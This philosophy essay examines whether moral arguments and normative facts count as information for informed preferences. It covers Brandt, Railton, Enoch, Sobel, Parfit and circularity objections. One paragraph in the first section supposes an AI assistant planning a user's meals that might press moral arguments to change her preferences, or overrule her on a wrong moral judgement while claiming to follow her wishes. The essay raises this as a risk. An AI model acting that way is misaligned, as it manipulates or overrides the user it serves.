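# Whether moral arguments and normative facts count as information for informed preferences

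## What is an informed preference, and where does the dispute about moral facts begin?

An informed preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant information and made no errors in using it. Many writers in moral philosophy and welfare economics hold that a person's good, or their reasons for acting, depend on their informed preferences rather than on what they happen to want at the moment. Writers generally agree that the relevant information includes facts such as what a drug does to the body or how a farmer keeps his animals. They disagree about whether it also includes facts about what is right or good, and the arguments for them.

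### Why not simply what people want?

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. This differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry observes that even if a gift to charity is morally good, it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. According to the desire theory, things go well for people when they get what they want. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) sets out the simplest version, in which a fulfilled desire benefits a person, a frustrated one harms them, and stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing comes about, even if the person never feels satisfied.

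This is a form of subjectivism, the view that a person's desires make things good for them or give them reasons. Someone who rejects subjectivism can agree that friendship is good for everyone and that nearly everyone wants friends, but a subjectivist holds that friendship is good for people because they want it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) says that on the subjectivist view desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it. Much of the view's appeal comes from a thought Heathwood reports, that it is hard to believe we benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

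People often want things without knowing the relevant facts. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he has no reason but thinks he does. He concluded that a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The case meets the first condition if we describe the man as wanting what is in the bottle, and the second if we describe him as wanting gin. Williams was writing about reasons, but a desire theorist of well-being must also account for the case, since the man gets the drink he asked for and it does him no good.

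One repair is to count only intrinsic desires, which are for something for its own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which are for something as a means. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and she gains nothing from it. The drinker's desire for the contents of that particular bottle is also instrumental, so the repair handles the petrol case too.

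Counting only what people want for its own sake does not rule out every ill-informed desire. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Ignorance can also keep a desire from forming. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tried it, but he has no desire to try it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an orphan raised by monks from his earliest years. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of what either life would be like. He might still have been better off outside.

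### The full-information formula

The standard remedy is idealisation, which means asking what a person would desire if they had better information, reasoning or imagination. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the proposal in steps, starting from the claim that x is good for me if and only if I desire x. This fails if I want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The next version therefore appeals to what I would desire if I had full information about x and its consequences. Critics of that version also required knowledge of the alternatives, the capacity to take in the information, experience of the lives on offer, and competence in fitting means to ends.

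By this point the improved person may have little in common with the original. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, saw the difficulty in a plate of caviar. A fully informed Griffin, with a trained palate, might want it. The actual Griffin would get nothing out of it, and whoever handed it to him would be doing him no favour. Most defenders of idealisation therefore turned the informed self into an adviser. What counts is what the informed Griffin would want the actual, untrained Griffin to want. In one line:

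*x is good for A if and only if A, fully informed and free of error, would want A to want x.*

A full-information theory holds that a person's good, or their reasons, depends in some way on what they would want with complete relevant information. Henry Sidgwick gave an early version in *Methods of Ethics*, on which the desirable is what a person would desire if they thought it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining it. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information. Peter Railton, in a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), added an adviser called A-plus, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own constitution and circumstances. Railton asks what A-plus would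 want A to want.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a queasy traveller abroad who craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, and so would want him to want clear fluids. Heathwood points out that Lonnie-Plus might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. If the theorist then stipulates that Lonnie-Plus is benevolent, the account defines what is good for Lonnie in terms of the wants of someone who already wants what is good for him.

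Some philosophers think desire theories do not need to appeal to informed desires. Mark Murphy has argued that the usual reasons for appealing to better-informed desires do not justify doing so. Heathwood agrees, and distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from what is good for them all things considered. Suppose a man craves a pie, unaware that he is allergic to it. Eating it is bad for him all things considered, because the resulting illness will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to go on a hike. But eating it can still be good for him in itself, and the simple desire theory is committed only to that. Heathwood's reply also does not assume that learning of the allergy would end the craving. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Eden Lin (2021) recalls arguing in 2019 that subjectivists do not need to idealise. Lin is not a subjectivist himself, because he thinks such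 theories are wrong about the well-being of newborn infants.

This simpler view handles more cases than one might expect, including the pineapple, because from the first mouthful a person who tries it and loves it is getting something he wants. If the simpler view is right, no facts help determine a person's good by informing his desires, so moral facts don't either. Information still matters, though. Anyone who advises the pie-eater needs to know about the allergy, and the question of what information a person should have before others act on his wishes remains open.

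Theories of reasons use the same idealization because they face a similar difficulty. A desire based on ignorance seems not to give a person a reason to act, just as satisfying it seems not to benefit them. Rival accounts therefore hold that a person has a reason to do something only if they would be motivated to do it under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists full information, Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and Williams's faultless deliberation among these conditions.

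### Which facts?

A normative fact is a fact about what is good, right, or supported by reasons, and moral facts are one kind. A person can state a non-normative fact without saying what is good, right, or to be done. For example, it is a non-normative fact that petrol burns the throat. It is also a non-normative fact that most people in some country approve of pig farming, because this is a fact about what they think, not about whether they are right.

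When full-information theorists specify the information, they usually limit it to non-normative facts. Heathwood's statement of the informed desire theory requires that the person know and vividly appreciate "all of the non-evaluative facts", and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on well-being has the same restriction. For Sobel, idealising is meant to give people an accurate view of "nonnormative facts" about what their options would be like to live through. Railton gives A-plus, the idealised version of a person A, "full factual and nomological information", meaning facts and laws of nature. Sidgwick remarked that the ideal element in his definition "does not introduce any judgment of value", although he preferred an account on which reason directs a person to aim at their own good. Brandt was stricter than any of them. According to James Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*,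 he barred even evaluative language from the process of reflection.

The restriction looks more questionable once we notice that people commonly want things because they think those things are good. A woman wants to write a great novel because she thinks a great novel is worth writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, following Aristotle, uses this point against desire theories in general, but it has a narrower use here. If desires often rest on beliefs about what is good or permissible, and such beliefs can be false, then a desire can depend on a false normative belief much as the drinker's depends on a false belief about a bottle. Williams's rule mentions false belief but does not specify what the belief must be about. Whether the two kinds of error are alike depends on whether there are normative facts and on what sort of facts they would be.

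### Ana and the three messages

Suppose Ana eats pork several times a week. She likes the taste and has never thought much about where it comes from. Over a month, she receives three messages.

The first is a report on how sows are confined, covering the size of the stalls, how long the animals spend in them, and how they behave there. The second is an argument that buying pork is wrong because it causes serious suffering for the sake of a small pleasure, and it is wrong to do that. The third is a single sentence from a friend whose judgement Ana trusts. The friend writes that eating pork is wrong and gives no reasons.

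Everyone in this debate counts the first message as information. If Ana had pictured a farmyard and the report shows her a row of stalls, then her old desire for pork was partly a desire for something that did not exist. Full-information theorists would all agree that what she wants after reading the report has a better claim to be her informed preference.

The second message is harder to classify. Some of it is non-normative, such as the claim that buying pork causes suffering, and the report may already have covered that. The principle about suffering and small pleasures is normative. If Ana accepted the principle all along but had never applied it to her dinner, the argument helped her reason from what she already believed. If she did not accept it, the argument offers her something new, and the question is whether that new thing is a fact. The essay *On the limits of idealized values*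 describes a similar case, in which a woman is drawn to average utilitarianism, the view that one should raise the average level of well-being. If she learned more about the view's counterintuitive implications, she would try to raise the total instead. She would be learning what her own view implies, which looks like a matter of logic, yet she would also be changing her mind about a moral question.

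The friend's verdict gives Ana the non-normative information that her friend thinks eating pork is wrong. If her friend is usually right about such matters, the verdict may also be evidence that eating pork is wrong, but it doesn't help her see why.

Vivid knowledge of the ordinary facts is sometimes enough to change what a person wants. *On the limits of idealized values* also describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano though he knows that the same money, given to a malaria charity, would be expected to save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving them meant, he would give the money away. But other people might not respond as Denny would. Heathwood considers people who want to torture kittens and finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always remove the desire. Suppose Ana learns all the ordinary facts about the sows, pictures them as vividly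 as anyone can, and still wants the pork. If only non-normative facts count as information, her preference is now as informed as it could be. But if moral facts count too, and eating pork is wrong, she may still lack the information that it is wrong.

How much this matters depends on whether informed preferences are meant to determine a person's well-being or her reasons for action. Sobel notes that theories of well-being have usually excluded some informed desires, to allow for people who knowingly sacrifice their own good, and that the test he traces to John Stuart Mill considers only preferences "independent of moral considerations". Ana's desire to spare the sows might therefore not affect her own well-being. Theories of reasons have typically made no such exclusion, so on those theories, if a moral fact changed what an informed Ana wanted, it would change what she has reason to do.

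The dispute matters in practice to anyone, including an AI system, who tries to give Ana what she would want if she were informed. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant built to serve users' informed preferences to plan her meals. On the narrow reading, the assistant may have to tell her the facts about the stalls, and if she still wants pork after taking them in, it should include pork. Pressing the moral argument on her as well would be an attempt to change her preferences rather than inform them. On the wide reading, withholding the argument could leave her less than fully informed. The assistant would also have to judge whether eating pork is wrong to work out what an informed Ana would want. If it judged incorrectly, it would overrule her while claiming to follow her own preferences.

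## Is it circular to count facts about value as information?

If normative facts count as information, a philosopher who uses informed preferences to explain what "good" means has a worse problem than Ana's assistant does, because the explanation can be circular.

Suppose that the full information in the formula for a person's good covers every relevant fact, including normative ones. Whether x is good for A is relevant to whether to want it, so A must know that too. The formula becomes:

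*x is good for A if and only if A, knowing among other things whether x is good for A, would want A to want x.*

The words "good for A" now appear on both sides of the formula, so someone who did not understand them could not learn their meaning from it. Nor could someone who understood them use the formula to find out whether music lessons were good for A, since they would need to know the answer before they could tell A. Subjectivists face a further difficulty, since they hold that things are good for A because informed A would want them. If informed A wants the lessons because they are good for A, each fact is explained only by the other.

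None of this makes the formula false. "A number is even if and only if it is even" is true, and explains nothing.

### A small model

A toy model illustrates what can go wrong. Let G be a set of things, and suppose someone tells A that exactly the things in G are good for A. Write r(G) for what A would then want, given that A already knows all the non-normative facts. If the message is true and the theory is correct, the things on the list must be the very things A wants after hearing it:

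*G = r(G)*

Mathematicians call such a G a fixed point of r. There may be many fixed points, one, or none, depending on how A responds to messages about value.

Suppose A is docile and wants whatever anyone calls good. Then every G satisfies the equation. With three candidates, say chess, gardening and music, there are eight possible lists, counting the empty one, and all eight pass. The theory cannot rule out that only chess is good for A, or that nothing is. If A is contrary and wants exactly the things left off the list, no list passes. Putting chess on the list makes A not want it, and leaving it off makes A want it, so the list is wrong about chess either way. If A ignores the message, exactly one list passes, but the message makes no difference, because A would have wanted the same things after learning only the non-normative facts.

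If A responds differently to being told what is good for A, the theory can have exactly one solution, and that solution can depend on this information. Suppose A wants to play music whatever anyone says, but wants lessons only on hearing that playing music is good for A. There are four possible lists of which of these two things are good for A, and only the list with both matches what A would want after hearing it. Without the information, A would want to play but not to take lessons. So a circular theory can still determine what is good for A, though how much it determines depends on how A responds.

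One way to pick a solution is to start with an empty list. We tell A that nothing is good, add whatever A wants anyway, and repeat with the new list. In the music case, we add music, then lessons, and then nothing more. If there are finitely many candidates and A never stops wanting something on hearing that more things are good, the procedure always ends in a solution. A subjectivist might welcome this procedure because it starts with what A wants without being told that anything is good. But it helps little with the docile person, who wants nothing when told that nothing is good. The theory then implies that nothing is good for them.

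Real people are sometimes docile in this way. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi (1992) imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and is drawn to both. Peter asks about his abilities, whether his interest will last, and his chances of a good job. Suppose the answers leave him evenly torn, and he would throw himself into whichever career a respected teacher said was better for him. Then either verdict would come true once he heard it. If "better for Peter" just means what Peter would want when fully informed, the teacher's verdict is a prediction of how he will respond to information that includes the prediction.

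### Brandt's value-free reflection

Richard Brandt avoided circularity by restricting what information could count. He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person rationally desires, and he could hardly do that if "rationally desires" relied on the notion of good. He therefore set strict rules for his test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a form of treatment. As Sennett explains, Brandt took from existing therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. He excluded evaluative language, the prestige of another person, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Each of these could bring someone's values into the process. For example, a patient who gives up smoking because a therapist he admires calls it disgusting may have learned nothing about smoking. Brandt called the process that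 remained after these exclusions "value-free reflection".

Under these rules, Ana can go over the report on the sows' stalls as often and as vividly as she likes, but she cannot use the principle that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure. Her friend's verdict is also excluded, both because it is evaluative and because it works through her trust in the friend. In the model, Ana receives no list G, so there is no equation to solve.

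Because Brandt kept value judgements out of his test to avoid circularity, he had to accept some troubling results. Some desires take hold so early in life that no amount of reflection shifts them, and he accepted that they count as rational because they survive the test. Sennett's example is an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. Harsanyi makes a similar complaint about a drug addict who concludes that he would be much better off without the drug, but whose craving survives the procedure. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure overrule his own judgement. But that judgement is evaluative, so Brandt could not include it without making his account circular.

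The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, finds another circle in Brandt's use of "relevant". Brandt counted information as relevant to a desire if it would affect the desire, and also expected relevant information to affect it. Suppose a drinker reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and still wants oblivion as much as before. By Brandt's definition, the findings are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational, so nobody can criticise him for ignoring relevant information. That result is hard to accept. This circle differs from the one about goodness, since an experimenter could find out what affects a desire without knowing what is good.

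Piper traces it to Brandt's decision to say that surviving reflection makes a desire rational, rather than that a desire survives because the person sees that it is rational. On the second view, the drinker could have been mistaken about whether a desire is rational, but reflection would also have become a way of detecting normative facts, which Brandt wanted to do without. Piper adds that even his version is not wholly free of values, since it ranks analysis and self-scrutiny above spontaneity. She does not object to this, because she thinks rational dialogue requires that much.

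J. David Velleman's 1988 paper *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* raises a different problem. People can represent the same facts in different ways, and what they want may depend on which way they use. Ana might read the width of a stall in centimetres, look at a photograph of it, or watch an hour of film shot from inside. The film might put her off pork even if the measurement does not. Brandt asked for an "ideally vivid" representation, but that does not settle which of these to use. If we choose the film because it leads people to better desires, the test relies on the notion of good. If we choose by some neutral rule, such as the greatest emotional impact, we need a reason to think that the desires it produces are the ones that matter. So even if the information leaves out the word "good", deciding how to present it can still involve value judgements.

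### Does the objection reach Railton?

Peter Railton also leaves normative facts out of the information, but his definition of a person's good differs from Brandt's. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he compares wants with tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person and the circumstances. Facts of the same sort explain why someone wants a thing, and Railton calls them the "reduction basis" of the want. He then looks for the facts that explain what A-plus, the fully informed A, would want A to want. For Lonnie, the queasy traveller who craves milk, these facts include his dehydration, the effects of different drinks, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. They give Lonnie what Railton calls an objective interest in clear fluids. A thing is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

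On this account, the facts about Lonnie, not Lonnie-Plus's want, make the fluids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain the want. Railton compares this to a sample of uranium with an objective one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Someone who knew all the physics would put the probability at one fifth, but their estimate would not make the chance one in five.

Telling Lonnie-Plus that clear fluids are good for Lonnie would teach him nothing, because he already knows about the dehydration and everything else that makes this true. If the verdict did affect what he would want in Lonnie's place, Railton's account would be circular again. Railton identifies the reduction basis as the facts A-plus would use in working out what to want in A's place, so those facts cannot include a verdict about A's good.

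In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Xuanpu Zhuang (2025) argues that the account still faces a problem. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Listening to music is good for David in itself, so an idealised David would want him to go. Zhuang asks how the rest of us could know that, and finds a problem with every answer.

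Perhaps we could not know that the idealised David would want music unless we already knew that music was good for him. Zhuang says the account may then be circular, since David's good seems to rest on what David thinks is good for him. This does not follow, because Railton requires facts about value to hold whether or not anyone has good reason to believe them. Our ignorance of David's interests therefore does not affect what they consist in. It is also not circular to say that some of David's wants have no further justification. The account would be circular if it said that the idealised David wants music because he judges it good for him, and that music is good for him because the idealised David wants it. Railton's account does not work that way, but a theory that gave David facts about his own good as information might.

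In practice, we are also less ignorant than that. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and we can learn something about both men's interests by watching them. If David has come home cheerful from every concert he has attended, we have some evidence about the festival.

Zhuang objects that such evidence makes David's good depend on his present state of mind, so that his good is no longer objective. Zhuang adds that it would overlook people who have never heard music but would love it. Railton can answer both points. He calls an interest objective if it does not depend on anyone's opinion about it, and he allows it to depend on David's psychology. The reduction basis includes the ability to acquire new tastes, so a person who has never heard music may have an interest in hearing it.

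Suppose finally that we know only that an idealised David would love music, while the actual David would be bored at the festival. Zhuang thinks that the idealised David's enthusiasm gives the actual David no reason to go. This case is like Griffin's plate of caviar, and Railton's adviser handles it in the same way, by asking what to want in the actual David's place. One can fairly ask Railton why David should care what his adviser wants. Railton answers that people who become vividly convinced that their informed selves would not want them to want something do feel that this counts against acting on the desire. He allows that the connection may be "merely psychological". David Enoch's question of why a subjectivist should idealise at all remains, but it is a different worry from circularity. Zhuang's own conclusion is moderate, and allows that natural facts about David could give him reasons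 even if nobody can tell what his idealised self would choose.

### Which normative facts create the circle?

Some beliefs about what is good for us need not create a circle, because we can spell them out in other terms. T. M. Scanlon argued that people desire things like friendship because they understand that these are good for them. Harsanyi agrees that our considered desires rest on the assumption that the thing will be good for us, which seems to make the account circular. But he says we know from experience, our own or other people's, that friendship is good for us. Friends give us company, emotional support and practical help, which satisfy our needs and desires. For solitary creatures who could not enjoy each other's company, he says, friendship would have no value in itself. On his view, a lonely man who learns that friendship would be good for him learns what friends would do for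 him, which Brandt could also count as information.

Moral facts need not create a circle either. Suppose that buying pork is wrong and that its wrongness does not depend on what anyone would want if informed. We can then say that what is good for Ana is what she would want if she knew, among other things, that buying pork is wrong. This explanation uses the word "wrong" but not "good for Ana". Anyone who accepts it gives up explaining Ana's good in wholly non-normative terms. That is a real loss for Brandt and Railton, who aimed for such an explanation, but not for theorists who never shared that aim.

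Theories of reasons are more vulnerable to the circularity objection. Many philosophers think that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it. If so, telling Ana that buying pork is wrong also tells her something about her reasons, and a theory that explains her reasons by her informed wants is circular again. Railton would avoid this problem, because he thinks that moral requirements may apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey them.

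Facts about other people's good can also form a loop. Suppose Ana wants for dinner only what is good for Ben, and Ben wants only what is good for Ana. If curry is good for Ben, Ana wants it, so it is good for her. Ben then wants it too, so it is good for him. The same holds for pizza. Harsanyi insists that people have genuinely altruistic desires, citing parents who make sacrifices for their children. Such desires seldom cause this problem, since children want food and play regardless of what their parents want.

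The largest loop arises when a theorist bases morality itself on informed preferences, as Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton all do. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi defines a person's "true preferences" as those the person would have with all the relevant factual information, the most careful reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He defines social utility in terms of everyone's true preferences, and the best moral rules as those that maximise social utility. Brandt explains wrongness by reference to the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society. Railton identifies the right act with what would be rational if everyone's objective interests counted equally. On any of these views, what is right depends on what people would want when informed, so the account is circular if what they would want when informed depends on their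 knowing what is right.

If facts about value count as information, the theory can imply that whichever verdict people have heard is correct. Suppose the suffering of the sows counts for 60 units, and pork is worth one unit to each of 100 people if they want it and nothing if they don't. All of them would stop wanting it if they learned that buying it was wrong. If they are told that it is wrong, nobody wants pork, so there is no benefit to outweigh the suffering, and buying it is wrong. If they are told that it is permissible, they all want it, and the benefit of 100 units outweighs the suffering, so buying it is permissible.

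The loop does no harm if moral messages cannot change whether the benefits of buying pork outweigh the suffering. If the suffering counted for 120 units, buying pork would be wrong whatever people heard. If it counted for 60, but 70 of the 100 people would want pork even after hearing that buying it is wrong, they would still benefit by 70 units, so only the verdict that buying pork is permissible would be consistent.

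A theorist can also avoid the circularity by working in two steps. The theorist first asks what people would want given only the non-normative facts, and derives morality from those preferences. The theorist then asks what people would want once they were told the moral results. In the original case, where 100 people want pork until they hear that it is wrong, this procedure makes buying it permissible. The drawback is that each person has two sets of informed preferences, and the theorist must say which set determines the person's good.

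Harsanyi also brings in some moral content when he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. This restriction creates no circle, because he does not derive it from social utility, but it does mean that informed preferences alone do not determine his morality. The sadist's preferences remain informed on his account, since he never suggests that sadists lack information.

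### Can a circular account still be informative?

The circularity objection assumes that the formula is supposed to explain value in terms of something else. Circularity is fatal to a reductive definition of that kind, but some philosophers aim only to trace a connection between two concepts without reducing either to the other. Consider the claim that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. The word "red" appears twice, so nobody could learn what red is from the claim alone. The claim is still informative, because it ties being red to how things look, and nothing comparable is true of being magnetic. Mark Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defends accounts of value of this kind.

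Someone who takes this view of a person's good can count normative facts as information. The account then implies that nothing is good for Ana if she would be indifferent to it when fully informed, which some philosophers would deny. The model suggests that how much else the account rules out varies from person to person. It rules out nothing for the docile A, and all but one possibility for the A who wants to play music.

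Many subjectivists would find this too modest. Enoch observes, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Against Utilitarianism*, that typical idealisers think the informed response constitutes the normative fact and does not merely track it, so that value depends on desire. Griffin, as Shemmer reports, reversed this order and held that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. That also removes the circle, since goodness no longer depends on desire, but informed desires are then at best evidence of what is good. The modest account explains neither in terms of the other, so it cannot explain why one career would be better for Peter, who is torn between history and mathematics.

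Even the modest account can turn out to be trivial. Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) warns against describing the ideal conditions as "whatever it takes" to get the right answer, and Johnston had a similar worry. The claim that people with normal sight can tell colours in daylight is substantive, since it might have been false, but it is trivially true that people can tell colours in whatever conditions it takes to tell them correctly. The same formula would hold for the number of stars or the date of Easter, so it would show nothing special about colour.

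Theories of informed preference can be circular in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose we say that Ana is fully informed only if she knows what is good for her and responds to it as she should. If she meets this condition, she will want the right things, but only because the condition requires it. The same problem arises if we replace "informed" with "rational", so anyone who appeals to a fully rational person's desires, as Michael Smith does, has to say what full rationality involves without stipulating that such a person wants what is good.

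The theorist can avoid triviality by specifying what Ana knows and how she reasons, and letting her own psychology determine how she responds. What she knows can include the fact that buying pork is wrong, if there is such a fact and it does not depend on informed preferences. But then Ana might learn that buying pork is wrong, reason without error, and still want the pork as much as before.

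## Why should information improve a desire if nothing is good before it is desired?

Keeping value out of the information avoids the circle but raises another difficulty for subjectivists. If nothing is good for Ana before she wants it, why should it matter whether she understands it correctly when she wants it? David Enoch raised this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), arguing that most subjectivists have no good reason to prefer informed desires to the desires people already have.

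### Enoch's watch

Enoch compares idealising a person's desires to maintaining a watch. We clean the mechanism and charge the battery because a well-maintained watch is more likely to show the right time, and the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were simply what the watch showed, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading" (Enoch, quoted by Sobel), and we would not need to maintain the watch to get the time right.

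Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A realist about value, who thinks some things are good or bad whether or not anyone wants them, can say that the marriage would be bad for her and that better information would help her desires match this fact. A subjectivist recognises no such independent fact and so cannot give this explanation. Enoch sees a dilemma for subjectivists. If they rely on actual desires, they can easily explain why those desires should count, but they must call the marriage good for her. If they rely on informed desires, they get a more plausible result, but the natural explanation of why information helps is the realist's.

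Enoch considers three other explanations that subjectivists might offer. The simplest is that informed desires give the right answers about cases like the marriage. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could in principle give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Sobel responds that anyone rigging a theory to fit our intuitions would be unlikely to choose this one, since critics complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of the idealisers' honesty, but it does not give a further reason to accept their theory.

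David Lewis suggested that idealisation follows a test people already use. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our reaction more when we have. Enoch answers that people trust the test because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is a value for it to detect. Jurjako (2024) retells Enoch's example in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. In it, some theorists who do not believe in God propose that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. They support this by noting that believers trust prophets in such conditions. But believers do so because they think there is a God whose wishes a prophet can discern, which the theorists reject.

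Jurjako doubts that ordinary people are realists about value in the way believers are about God. He cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, in which about 51% of people classed the rightness of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue and 41% as a matter of personal choice. Even people who classed abortion, assisted suicide and stem-cell research as moral issues mostly regarded disagreement about them as a matter of opinion. Enoch anticipated evidence of this kind. He thinks that whether people are realists depends on what their practice of giving reasons commits them to, which may differ from what they say when asked. A person can call abortion a matter of opinion and still argue about it as though one side were mistaken, so the survey does not settle the question.

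The last explanation is revisionary. A subjectivist can admit that ordinary talk about value assumes facts about value that don't depend on desire, deny that such facts exist, and offer informed desire as the best available replacement. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to this view. This is a large concession because Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton among those who proposed their theories with roughly this aim. But a revisionist has to tell the woman that her question about the marriage, as she understood it, rested on a mistake, and then answer a slightly different question.

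Jurjako also questions what the watch example shows. Even if being red is just a matter of looking red in daylight, someone who sees a car under an orange lamp should wait for daylight before judging its colour. So it can make sense to improve the conditions in which we respond to something without assuming a truth independent of all responses. This theory of colour gives anyone who accepts it a reason to seek daylight, but it doesn't explain why red should be defined by how things look in daylight rather than lamplight. Jurjako suggests that evolution may explain this, since colour vision helps animals recognise food and mates, and does so most reliably by day. Subjectivists need a comparable reason for preferring informed desires.

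### Is it inconsistent to ask for true beliefs?

Derek Parfit made a sharper complaint against Humeans, who follow David Hume in denying that reason can criticise what a person ultimately wants. According to Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, Parfit thought it inconsistent of Humeans to favour desires based on true beliefs about an object's features while denying that those features give anyone a reason to want or avoid the object. A Humean insists that Williams's drinker should know that petrol is poisonous. Parfit would ask why that fact matters if it is not already a reason not to drink the petrol.

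In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit holds that the natural features of things give us reasons to want them. For example, a drug's being safe and effective gives us a reason to prefer it. He calls these reasons "object-given". On this view, information matters because it makes people aware of the features that give them reasons. According to the desire-based theories he opposes, nothing about an object gives us a reason to want it for its own sake.

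The Humean position is not strictly contradictory, however. Parfit says that on desire-based theories, a fact is relevant if knowing it might affect our motivation. This definition does not mention reasons, so a Humean can ask for all the relevant facts without admitting that any of them are reasons. But Humeans still have to answer Enoch's question of why a desire should have more authority after a person has learned these facts.

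Parfit's view has its own difficulty. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) finds it puzzling that reasons would match people's concerns so closely if they did not depend on what people care about. He discusses an example from the philosopher Yifan Sun, who has a reason to call his mother when she expects a call but not when she is napping. Jurjako thinks the natural explanation is that Sun cares about her. A realist can reply that Sun's caring is one of the facts that give him a reason, but Jurjako then asks why caring should have that role.

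### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel thinks subjectivists have had a good answer to Enoch all along. His example is finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil whichever comes first. We could do all this double-blind, with nobody knowing which flavour would win. These precautions are meant to show the taster what each flavour is really like, and they do not assume that one flavour is best for the taster apart from the taster's own preferences.

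Sobel thinks informed desires are better for the same reason. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If wanting something is what makes it good for her, we should check that she wants the thing itself and not something she has confused with it. The information she lacks is a non-normative fact about what the marriage would be like. Sobel allows that in the ordinary sense she does want to marry him. He means that her desire does not respond to what the marriage would be, as when people say they did not "really" want something they got.

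Perhaps tasters only learn from the ice-cream test how to get what they already wanted, a flavour they enjoy. Donald Hubin bases a theory on a similar idea. He counts only actual intrinsic desires, and treats a person's disappointment with something as a sign that the person never intrinsically wanted it. Enoch objects that Hubin too must explain why some actual desires count and others do not.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Part of the appeal of subjectivism is the idea that a person's good should engage them, and he thinks this means them as they are now, not an improved version. Sobel is unconvinced. If he would love butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, it already suits him, and being offered some would not be alienating. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and do not worry that the desires they form from the answer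 will be foreign to them. People also feel alienated from some of their actual desires, and a subjectivism based on actual desires would have to count those.

Sobel's reply is well supported, but it requires an accurate forecast of each option, and he has elsewhere doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every option at once. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Sobel accepts that it would damage the full-information theory if we cannot make sense of a person who knows what all the options are like.

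In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel and maintains his objection. He again observes that philosophers who reduce normative facts to our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and privilege some of them. One can press this point against Sobel's distinction. Suppose an informed desire does fit its object better than an uninformed one. A realist can say that this matters because the object may have something good about it that a person with a false picture would miss. Sobel has to say that the fit matters in itself. That is a natural view for a subjectivist and not obviously ad hoc, but someone who does not already find subjectivism attractive has little reason to accept it.

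### Liking something and setting out to get it

Jian thinks Sobel's answer works for only one kind of subjectivism. On a liking-based theory, a desire matters because it usually reflects what a person would enjoy. On a motivation-based theory, it matters because it reflects a favourable attitude towards a future state of affairs that the person is set to bring about. What a person favours and what he would enjoy can differ, as when someone commits himself to becoming a successful lawyer and then does not enjoy the work.

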